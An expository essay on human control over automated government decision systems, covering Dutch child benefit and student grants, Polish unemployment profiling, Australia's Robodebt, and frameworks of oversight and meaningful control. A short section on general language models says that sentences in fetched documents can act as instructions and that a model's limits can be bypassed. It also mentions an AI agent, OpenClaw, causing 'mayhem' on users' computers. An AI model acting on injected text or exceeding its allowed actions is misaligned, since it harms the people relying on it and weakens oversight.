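# Human control over narrow automated systems that apply governance rules

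## Rules, the systems that apply them, and the people in charge

Many governments use computers to apply their rules in routine cases. Software works out whether a family qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a person owes or what a speeding driver must pay, and usually no official reviews the case. The usual account of who is in charge is that people write the rules, the program applies them, and anyone unhappy with the result can take it up with a person. Dutch child benefit, which has run on algorithms since 1990, is a useful case for seeing how this works in practice because most of the steps are on the public record.

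### From birth certificate to payment

The Dutch parliament wrote the General Child Benefit Act, which gives parents of children under 18 a right to a regular payment. The Act names a public agency, the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), to apply it. According to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Voorstel van wet*, a draft bill to amend the Act, the SVB establishes whether a right exists when someone applies. The Act also determines the amount. The base amount is adjusted twice a year for changes in consumer prices. The Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette, gives one adjustment as 1.76%, based on the change in the price index between October 2024 and April 2025.

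Parents do not have to tell the SVB about a birth. Under a decision in the Staatscourant (2018), the population register subscribes the agency to a newborn's record as soon as the date of birth appears there. The SVB's software then combines the municipality's data on child and parents and works out whether to send an application form. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe the later steps in *Automated Discretion*. The parents check an application that the computer has already prepared, and in a standard case they need to do nothing else. In 2014 the computer made the decision in 77% of cases. It also changes the amount when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents see no written decision unless they ask for one.

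The agency now gives a higher figure. SVB's *Child benefit*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a decision tree that makes 90% of decisions without staff. (The two figures may not count the same decisions, since the entry also covers changes such as a house move or the birth of another child.)

Zouridis and colleagues found that information managers inside the executing organisation chose which data to use and programmed the calculations. Staff take over when the program stops, typically because a case has a fraud flag, or because it involves another country and the database lacks the facts. A parent who disagrees with the outcome can talk to a staff member. According to an explanatory memorandum on Internetconsultatie.nl, the SVB also sends messages about the start and end of child benefit rights to the Dienst Toeslagen, the agency for means-tested allowances,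 which uses them to set a second benefit called the child budget.

### Making a rule and executing it

Making a governance rule means deciding, with authority over others, what they must do or what they will get. Executing it means applying it to particular cases. The policy maker is whoever has the authority to set or change the rule, and a system designer is anyone who turns it into software, data fields, thresholds or instructions to a model. A person's rank doesn't determine which of these roles they are performing. The minister who announces new child benefit amounts every six months is executing a rule, because the Act has already fixed the formula.

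The SVB also carries out rules, and it can object to a change but must implement it if it becomes law. In its spring 2026 decisions, the government again tied child benefit for 16- and 17-year-olds to their entitlement to student finance. SVB (2026), a letter about bottlenecks in the agency's work, objected that the change would undo an earlier simplification and add complexity.

In its register entry, the SVB makes the bolder claim that the outcome is the same whether a human or an algorithm does the assessment, because both follow the law. That is probably right for a child born in Utrecht to parents who live there, since the decision under the Act depends on a few facts that the population register holds. The claim is less convincing for harder cases. Zouridis and colleagues report that some cases stayed with staff because coding a valid interpretation of the law would have been too complicated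 or too expensive. Cases like these need some discretion, which officials have where a rule leaves room for judgment about a particular case. What happens to that discretion when a computer takes over the files depends on how officials used it before.

### What officials did with the rules

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials make policy as well as carrying it out. Officials such as welfare workers and police officers have too little time for all their cases, and their rules never fully cover each person's situation. Lipsky wrote that the routines and shortcuts these officials settle on "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

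*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts with officials of the kind Lipsky described, using the Dutch State Student Grants Department as an example. The department decided which students were gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much each would get. Its officials knew most of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how things were going. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They could give a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. Occasionally the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

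So the human baseline was never perfect obedience to the rule, nor was it always kind judgment. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) supports this with recent data. It models exceptions as something an official has to ration over a fixed period. The official does best by departing from the standard recommendation only when the expected improvement for the person exceeds a threshold, which changes with the official's situation. The paper compares this model with records from a homelessness service, where overrides (decisions to depart from the recommended course) peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The Monday peak may partly reflect who turns up that day. But if the model is roughly right, the same person could get an exception one week and not another, under the same rule and the same official.

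### From officials to designers

Computers came to the grants office in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis describe how automating one step forced the office to formalise the steps before it. A printed letter requires fixed categories of outcome, which require a standard assessment, which in turn requires the same data from everyone. By the early 1980s, the officer was still formally responsible for the decision, but in practice he only pressed a button to accept or reject what the computer proposed.

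A new Student Finance Act in 1986 laid down the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. The computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From about 1996 the form processors began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system drew on tax and municipal records. Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy, and compare them roughly like this:

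| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None for executing staff |

The discretion had moved to the people who built the system. They had to settle what vague terms meant, pick definitions and decide which databases to connect. Some of those choices were legal interpretations that courts could reject. For example, the administrative court did not accept how the designers of the student finance program had translated the rules on travel expenses.

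Exceptions also became harder to make. An official can soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system, a point *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) makes about American welfare offices. Dutch prosecutors, for example, could reduce a speeding fine under the old criminal procedure if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved such offences to administrative law and a central computer system, with a fixed fine for each excess speed, and the law stopped allowing that reduction.

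Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this change. A program cannot look out of the window to see whether the student came by car, and they cited research in similar agencies that found better legal quality where software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors in that research came from partial support, where civil servants relied too heavily on the system. Their claim covers only large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed law, particularly law with an if/then structure. A statute that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to turn into a decision tree. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

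The 2020 update, which includes the child benefit case, indicates that front-line discretion had not vanished as completely as the 2002 table suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that operational staff still had room for interpretation but that the computer system hid it. In complex areas of law, staff could still influence a result by how they entered the facts.

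Designers had gained discretion. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building from the main operation and proposes small changes for management to approve. Systems had also become linked in chains. The Dutch tax authority's computers decide about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and the income figures go into a national database that other agencies use for their own means tests. In both of the 2020 case studies, developers had added to the software over many years, until even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Formal authority had not shifted, and a minister or senior manager still has to approve every new application or link.

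Data analysts had also appeared as a new profession. They search an agency's records for patterns, such as the kinds of case that tend to be fraudulent, and suggest whom to check. They use a different kind of program from the one that pays child benefit.

### Three kinds of executing system

A narrow system is built for, or confined to, a single defined task. The child benefit program is narrow and runs on decision rules. A designer wrote each condition by hand, and the same facts always produce the same result. If the result is wrong, someone can in principle trace it to a line of code, although the 2020 case studies suggest that finding that line can be hard.

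In a trained scoring model, a learning procedure sets the conditions instead of a person. Designers supply past cases with known outcomes, the procedure finds the combinations of traits that went with each outcome, and the finished model gives each new case a score. Someone then picks a threshold, the score at which the agency starts to treat a case differently. The SVB built a model of this general type to predict the likelihood that a person registered as living alone actually lived with somebody, which can affect the amount of a benefit. The purpose was to gain experience, and the SVB never used the model and has stopped developing it.

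The example shows that scores fit awkwardly with rules. The legal question is whether the person lives alone, but the model estimates how closely the person resembles others who did not, and no benefit rule depends on resemblance. A score is therefore easier to defend as a way of choosing whom to check than as a finding about anyone. The SVB uses algorithms to create risk profiles, and an employee may check a citizen who fits one. At the time of the 2020 study, the Dutch tax authority was planning to replace its pre-defined fraud-risk rules with data analysis.

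The newest kind is a general language model confined to one task. Such a model is trained on a vast body of text and can respond to almost any request, so designers restrict it with instructions, a chosen set of documents and limits on what it may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives an invented example from an Indian insurer. A claims officer asks an assistant whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). The software fetches passages from the policy documents, the model writes an answer, and the officer records "not covered" in the file. An insurance policy is a contract, not a statute, but a benefits agency could use the same arrangement to answer questions about its own regulations.

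Here the assistant's narrowness depends on the restrictions around the model. The model receives instructions and fetched documents as one continuous text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. Giving the assistant permission to update claim records or trigger payments would widen its task without changing the model. The SVB still uses its older systems. Its plan for 2026, adopted in October 2025, lists no applications in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, and much of the agency's IT effort goes into modernising the ageing system at the centre of its work.

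### In, on and over the loop

People who write about human control describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle from data to decision to effect. In the common version, given by Darapaneni and colleagues, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches the system run and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the aims and reviews totals.

In its plan, the SVB aims to make 90% of domestic child benefit decisions on time in 2026, against a general norm of 96%, and 45% of decisions that involve another country. These totals show a ministry official that cross-border families will often wait, but give no information about individual families.

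Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop by asking what happens if that person does nothing. There is no output unless the person in the loop acts, whereas output goes ahead unless the person on the loop steps in to prevent, change or override it. On-the-loop interventions need not happen while the system is running; *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the distinction, also lists asynchronous and anticipatory oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role, and hold that having to click "approve" on every case, and doing so without real judgment, does not make someone an overseer.

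The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s was in the loop in this sense, since he had to press a button to approve the computer's proposal, but he may have overseen very little. The few officials whom the reorganised agency kept in its objections department after 1986 were on the loop. Decisions went out without them and they never saw most files, but they could look at a case afresh when a student objected.

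## What control requires, and whether a narrow task secures it

The officials in the Dutch grants office's objections department could correct an individual student's grant, but the program that decided everyone else's kept running unchanged. They had some control, but much less than the phrase "people are in charge" suggests. Writers on the subject disagree about how much control is enough and whether machines should apply rules at all.

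### The case for delegation, and a case against

The software engineer Rahul Chandel argues for delegating compliance checks to software in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM. His team ran a messaging platform that sent two million confirmations, regulatory notices and compliance alerts per second across 47 markets. Every new algorithm led to weeks of legal review, and European requirements stopped the whole operation for several weeks. Chandel concluded that the checks should run inside the system, at its speed. Software would block an algorithm that broke a jurisdiction's rules, quarantine suspicious transactions immediately and log each decision.

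A reader objected in the comments that this was like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that he had meant something more modest, "Humans Define the Rules, AI Executes Them". In his version, regulators and lawyers set the limits first, and the system has kill switches and stops to pass complicated cases to an expert. He also restricted the proposal to operational work such as fraud detection and transaction monitoring, leaving out criminal justice and medical coverage. In February 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a similar division of labour, with AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

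Speed and consistency are advantages, and Bovens and Zouridis also saw gains in legal quality when software took over whole decisions. But Chandel goes further in his post than in his reply. In the post he wants systems that "interpret and enforce evolving policies without human mediation", and the designers of the Dutch student finance program acquired their discretion through interpretation. He also writes that his systems were more reliable than manual review, but gives no figures for the comparison.

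Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, would reject even the modest version. Ford borrows a design principle from computer science that separates mechanism (tools that people can use for many ends) from policy (the right way to use those tools). He accepts AI in mechanism, such as a sensor that measures a car's speed, but holds that it has no legitimate role in defining, implementing or enforcing policy. For him, policy includes deciding whether the driver deserves suspicion, and even recommending which neighbourhoods should get more police attention.

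Ford uses "AI" to mean machine learning, and most of his objections depend on that. A model trained on past cases gives people no written principle they could understand and contest. It absorbs discrimination from its data, including kinds that nobody thought to check for. It bases future norms on past behaviour, which tends to count against anyone unusual. It also hands self-government to a guardian that doesn't represent the governed or answer to them. Ford doesn't think a human in the loop would help, because the person will usually accept the AI's recommendation and can blame the AI if the recommendation turns out wrong.

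Much of this does not apply to the child benefit program, because its conditions come from a public Act, not from a dataset of past decisions. It does apply to the SVB's abandoned model for predicting who secretly lived with a partner or housemate. Ford holds that people must not let AI decide whom to suspect, while Chandel names fraud scoring as a good place to start. Their disagreement is largely about whether choosing whom to check is carrying out a rule or making one.

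Ford's line is also harder to maintain than it looks. Where the law sets a fine for each excess speed, as Dutch law has since 1990, the sensor's reading determines the fine, and an error in the mechanism produces a wrong one. Someone who accepts the line still needs to ask whether people can find and correct mistakes in the uses it permits.

### The principal and the agent

Political scientists have a standard theory of what goes wrong when a principal, such as a parliament, delegates a task to an agent, such as an agency or a contractor. The principal can't fully observe the agent's actions, and the agent may want something different. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply this theory to AI systems by going through its usual assumptions.

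Some assumptions of principal-agent theory carry over easily to automated systems. The system's output affects the principal's goals, and the principal has to judge the system mainly by results. Other assumptions need adjusting. A human agent may shirk out of self-interest, whereas a program has no interests, but its output can still depart from what the principal wanted if the training data are biased or someone specified the objective badly. The theory also assumes that the principal can dictate terms. A government that buys from an outside supplier often can't, and its position gets weaker once it has lost the staff who used to do the work. Principals also want capable agents, but an agent far more capable than its principal is hard to monitor or overrule.

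Wuttke and colleagues group the resulting problems under three headings:

- **Assessability:** can the principal tell how the system reaches its decisions?
- **Dependency:** could the principal still take the work back, or has it lost the expertise?
- **Contestability:** can people challenge a decision and get it corrected?

They call the overall danger "failure by success". Early speed gains and cost savings encourage wider use, while the problems go unnoticed until they are hard to reverse.

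These problems can arise without machine learning. In the two Dutch case studies from 2020, people had written the software by hand, and IT experts still couldn't separate its decision rules from the rest of the process. The theory also simplifies by assuming a single, unified principal. For child benefit, parliament sets the formula, an agency applies it, and information managers program the calculations. An explanation that satisfies the information managers may be useless to a member of parliament.

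Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to see how the public reacts to these problems. They analysed answers from 1,198 members of an online panel, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three descriptions, covering tax returns, welfare applications and bail risk assessments, and answered questions after each one. The researchers randomly assigned which version of each description a person saw. In one version, human officials did the work, and the text mentioned delays and mistakes. In another, AI did it faster and at lower cost. The remaining versions described the same benefits of AI and added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

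The favourable description of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Although it included no bad news about AI, it also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a paragraph about one of the problems had much larger effects. The sense of losing control averaged 4.14 when humans did the work and between 5.36 and 5.43 with the added paragraphs, a rise of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust fell below its level in the human version, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

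Some of that is probably a reaction to the stories. The dependency text about taxes, for example, describes an authority that laid off its auditors. Systematic errors then affected self-employed people, and the remaining staff lacked the expertise to find the cause. Readers saw that the arrangement had already failed, but no version described a human tax office in a similar crisis. Nothing in the favourable text should have alarmed anyone, so its small effect is more interesting than the large effects of the other texts.

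The experiment also measures how much control people feel they have, not how much they actually have. For instance, respondents said how far they agreed that "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions affecting their lives. People could feel comfortable with a system that nobody can stop, or powerless under one that officials correct every week.

### What actual control consists of

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate two ideas that laws and guidelines often run together. Control takes place before or during operation and tries to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and tries to detect failures, repair them or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. A coded limit on the size of a payment would be control, and an appeal to a human official is oversight. (Their line isn't perfectly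 clean. A factory with a human quality inspector can count as an automated line under oversight or as one larger system with a person in the loop.)

Control and oversight have different preconditions. Control requires either a person who can judge quickly enough or limits defined beforehand. If no one is watching, designers must already have formalised every situation in which those limits matter. Oversight depends above all on being able to detect failures. To repair them, someone must also be able to reverse the result or compensate for it, as a bank does when it claws back a fraudulent transfer.

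Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for the person overseeing a system. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow through, which is difficult if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means they have to want to reduce the risk. In this account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, and adding the fourth makes them effective.

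An overseer doesn't get causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. Unattractive options still count as real, including ones almost nobody would take, such as switching off a benefits system on payment day. Having no real option also seems to change how people see their role. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a crash than participants who had one.

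One official would struggle to meet all these conditions for a whole benefits system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another watches the aggregate results and redesigns the system, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. That seems more realistic than having one person check everything. Participants in the AI grading workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) found that approach ineffective and frustrating. But dividing the work can also leave gaps. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

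*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more philosophical account, drawn from the debate about autonomous weapons. It allows any number of devices and people between a human decision and its effect, provided two conditions hold. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. The paper expresses this with conditionals from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For example, the system would register that a person lives alone if that were true, and would not if it were false. Both conditionals must hold across a suitable range of circumstances, including ones that haven't come up yet.

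Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Someone later noticed that it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was never tracking the animal, despite its good results.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that same person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails this condition, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split could easily arise between a benefits agency's developers and its caseworkers.

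Tracking suits the execution of rules because the reasons a system tracks may belong to legislators or policy makers and need not be the operator's. Tracking doesn't make a rule good, so people can have meaningful control over a system that carries out an unjust law.

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that even after a designer settles whose reasons count and what happens when they conflict, the reasons may not favor any single action. Suppose a rule requires an official to weigh a family's need against its record of late reporting. Two careful officials might reach different answers without either being wrong. Software has to give some answer, so the designer's method for breaking such ties effectively becomes part of the rule.

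Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. The difference can depend on one setting, which determines whether the computer waits for approval or goes ahead after a short time unless the person vetoes the action. In the terms of *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a computer that waits for approval has a gate, and one that goes ahead unless vetoed has a switch.

A policy maker's role is roughly to set limits before the system runs. Manheim and Homewood would call that control. Baum and Laux count it as a corrective role only if the person can observe how the system behaves and then revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is just design. This weakens the claim that people keep control because they write the rules. Passing the Act isn't enough for a parliament to oversee child benefit. It would also need to find out how the program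 applies it, and be able to act on what it finds.

### Four practical tests

The accounts use their terms differently but require many of the same abilities. For a system that applies governance rules, four questions cover these requirements fairly well.

| Test | Question | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Can people find out what the system does and notice when it goes wrong? | Epistemic access, assessability, detection of failures |
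| Change | If the policy maker's reasons change, can people make the system's behaviour change too? | Tracking, limits that people can revise |
| Stop | Can people halt the system, or take cases away from it, and still get the work done? | Causal power, low dependency |
| Undo | Can people reverse a wrong decision and repair its effects? | Contestability, remedial oversight |

Effective control means passing all four tests in practice. A minister may have the legal power to suspend a program and still fail the stop test because no staff remain to process claims by hand. A court may order an agency to repay a benefit, but the money won't restore a home a family lost in the meantime.

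People first need to know that a system is failing, since they rarely stop or correct one they believe is working. They may have one of the other abilities without the rest. Changing a program usually affects future cases but not past decisions, and stopping it can make matters worse for anyone still waiting for a payment.

The tests leave out self-control and fitting intentions, which belong to individual people. They assess what an institution is able to do, and the officials of an institution that passes may still not bother to do it. The tests also don't require one person to have every ability. An objections officer might undo a decision that only a developer could have prevented, but someone then has to tell the developer, or the program will make the same decision again.

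### What a narrow task limits

A narrow task helps with some of this by restricting what a system can do and, usually, the range of inputs it has to handle. The child benefit program can get an amount wrong, but it can't start an investigation into a family's taxes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the pump in a car's fuel injection system, which works too quickly for any person to supervise. Engineers control it through strict limits programmed in advance.

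Designers can also test a system thoroughly when it has few inputs. A rule that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. This is a strong argument for keeping the task small, but the tests only cover cases that the ten facts describe properly. Manheim and Homewood point out that this kind of control relies on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that designing it becomes impossible if the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action.

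A small task can affect many people. The Dutch tax authority's computers decide roughly 9.9 million returns a year. If a coding error affected one in 200 returns, about 49,500 people would get a wrong assessment in the first year. An official who misread the same provision would make the mistake only in their own files, and a colleague who had read it correctly might notice.

A narrow task also does not ensure that the system measures the right thing. The husky classifier measured the wrong thing even though its task was about as narrow as one could design. A benefits agency's model might similarly rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is about. If the model used high water consumption as a sign of a second person in the home, it would mistake someone who lives alone with a leaking pipe for a couple. The model might do well on past cases, and its designers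 could describe its single task in one sentence, but it would fail the tracking condition for that person.

Dependence may even grow faster when the task is narrow. An agency has to keep an official if a program does only part of the job, but it can let the official go once a program does the whole of a well-defined job, and it then loses the knowledge of how to do the work. The tax authority in the British survey text got into trouble this way with software that only checked tax returns.

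A system's role can also grow while its code stays the same. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that somebody on board can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the operator starts using the car to transport children. In public administration, this often happens when databases are newly connected. Other agencies now use the tax authority's income figures in their means tests, so an error in a tax assessment can reduce a benefit. The tax official who corrects the assessment may have no power to restore the benefit.

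### When a general model fills the narrow role

A general language model is narrow only for as long as its designers can hold it to one task.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider says he used to think self-governing online communities needed software that always gives the same output for the same input, because otherwise power would shift to whoever runs the servers. He now reluctantly takes seriously the idea that a community could write a constitution in ordinary language and have an AI agent work out how to apply it. The appeal is that members wouldn't need a programmer. If this worked for public rules, it could return some of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis saw moving to system designers.

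On the change test, that looks like an improvement, since a policy maker could read the text and amend it directly. But no one can predict from the instructions alone what the model will do with a particular case. Schneider acknowledges that outputs vary even when the prompt is the same, and that models bring biases from their training. He suggests that a well-written constitution could compensate for the biases, but this is more a hope than a finding. Exhaustive testing also becomes impossible. Running 1,024 combinations once each proves little if a second run can give different answers, and an applicant's letter can't be reduced to ten yes-or-no facts.

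The company that supplies a model may also update it while an agency is using it. How claims are handled could then change even though the policy maker has not changed the rule and nobody at the agency has changed the instructions.

The limits on a general model's actions are also less secure. A hand-written benefits program has no code for browsing the web or writing to a journalist. A general model may be able to do both, and its training and instructions keep it to the task. Manheim and Homewood treat these as genuine controls, but a user can bypass them by changing the instructions or retraining the model. Things can also go wrong when nobody is trying to bypass the limits. Schneider mentions people who handed their computers over to OpenClaw, an AI agent, and saw "all kinds of mayhem".

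An agency can recover part of the control it loses by putting limits outside the model. If the model can only draft a decision, and ordinary software checks the amount against the statute before any money moves, a strange answer does less damage. Schneider similarly suggests that a supermajority vote could override a community's bot. Such checks work best for the parts of a rule that somebody can write down exactly. If the model has to assess whether a family had a good reason for missing a deadline, the agency would still have to decide what it wants the model to treat as a good reason.

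## Turning a rule into something a machine can apply

With ordinary software, an agency has to settle what counts as a good reason for a missed deadline before the program handles its first case. Someone has to interpret the rule's text, choose the data, find proxies for facts the agency can't observe, deal with exceptions, set thresholds and test the result. In practice, teams move back and forth between these steps. The rule usually leaves several options open at each step, and the person who chooses among them may have no authority to make rules.

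### Interpreting the text

A speed limit seems like the easiest rule to program, since the computer only has to compare two numbers. Four American academics tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper for a 2013 conference on robotics and law. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, they gave 52 programmers a real car's speeds over an hour-long commute. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

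The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to implement "the letter of the law". Some of the others also received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and a spoken briefing on it.

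For the same drive, the number of tickets ranged from zero to as many as there were sensor readings above the limit. With one reading per second, three minutes slightly over the limit could produce no tickets or 180. The students had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offence or many, and whether a long offence was worse than a short one. They also had to decide whether to allow any tolerance, as most police officers do. Tolerance mattered because the car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit.

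The students had no legal training, and the published range gives only the extremes, so an agency's own programmers might agree more often. But a better lawyer would still have had to pick an answer. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the results cautioned against outsourcing such work, because details that look minor need a decision by someone with rule-making authority. When the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, they said no. (One would have agreed if she could add a secret exception for herself.)

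When programmers work from a written specification, whoever writes it chooses how to interpret the rule. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, describes how French agencies build systems that apply statutes. The programmers work from a specification in ordinary language and often never look at the statute itself, so they have no reason to notice a misreading in the specification.

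### Choosing the data

In 2014 all of Poland's public employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles with the same software. Profile I gave access mainly to job placement. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training, subsidised jobs and other help, but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. People in profile III didn't have to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes, and there were hardly any alternatives.

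The statute required help "appropriate" to a person's needs and left the method open. A ministerial regulation then listed 15 factors under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it. The program turned these factors into 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The software added up the points under each heading, multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs to recommend a profile. Caseworkers could override the recommendation but rarely did.

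The program and the law differed in several places:

| What the law provided | What the program did |
|---|---|
| A person's "reasons" for registering, in the plural | Accepted one main reason from a fixed list |
| "Readiness to adapt to labour market requirements" | Counted willingness to move house, work abroad or work without a contract |
| Fifteen factors with no weights, for offices to judge case by case | Gave fixed points to every answer |
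| Help appropriate to individual needs | Divided people in proportions that the ministry had chosen beforehand |

The item about working without a contract is the strangest, because the Polish Labour Code requires a written contract. The statute also didn't require anyone to move or work abroad. But in its handbook, the ministry counted every answer to that question except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude. An unemployed person who insisted on their legal rights could therefore look harder to employ than one who gave them up.

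The questions came from a team of ministry officials and staff from eight employment offices. Participants later said they settled the first scores by brainstorming and arguing, without statistical analysis. A statistician joined late, mostly to fine-tune the questionnaire and adjust the formula.

The team wrote the questionnaire before the law was passed. They began work in June 2012, had a first version with scores by the end of January 2013, and finished a few weeks before the ministry published its draft regulation on 30 December 2013. Parliament passed the statute in March 2014. "We did some things a bit in the dark", one participant recalled, because the draft law was secret. The regulation's list of factors was probably based on the questionnaire.

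A shortage of money explains much of this. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to a legal priority group, but in 2011 fewer than 13% received any of these programmes. The ministry did not secure more funding, so it used the questionnaire to redefine who should get help. Some team members also thought the law was bad and saw the program as a way around it.

In Poland, senior ministry officials kept most of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis expected to pass to system designers, and they used the design work to make choices that parliament never saw. The ministry also kept the formula secret because it said people would manipulate their answers. A watchdog, the Panoptykon Foundation, obtained the documents after an administrative court ruled that they were public information. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on personal data belonged in the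 statute, and the government withdrew the system in 2019.

### Replacing a legal test with a proxy

Australia's Robodebt scheme started from a much clearer rule. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings, but the tax office had only the total each employer reported, often for a whole year. The department's program divided that total evenly across the fortnights and used the average as a proxy for actual income.

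Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. The year's income is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The person truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the program assigns them 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 300 dollars (both figures are invented), the program would find an overpayment of 350 dollars a fortnight, or 4,550 dollars in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, it would demand 5,005 dollars from someone who owes nothing.

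The mistake doesn't cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates income for the 13 fortnights the person worked, but they weren't claiming then, so there is no underpayment to offset the apparent overpayment.

Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Officials had used it before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the public inquiry's findings. But steady earnings were a poor assumption for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that lawmakers had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work.

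The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the scheme's scale. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The refunds and write-offs cover debts based wholly or partly on averaging, so an unknown number of the people included may have owed something.

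Compliance staff in the Department of Human Services came up with the idea. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that it might be inconsistent with the legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a briefing in February 2015 that mentioned a need for legislative change. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet, officials had removed any mention of averaging, and the text stated that there would be no change in how income was assessed. The commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who didn't know the history. Most of the people entitled to change the legal test probably didn't know that the program they approved replaced it.

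### When a case doesn't fit

Every program also needs an instruction for cases where information is missing or the general rule gives a bad result. The Dutch child benefit program stops and passes the file to a staff member. Robodebt applied the average and raised a debt if a person didn't explain the gap between the two sets of records.

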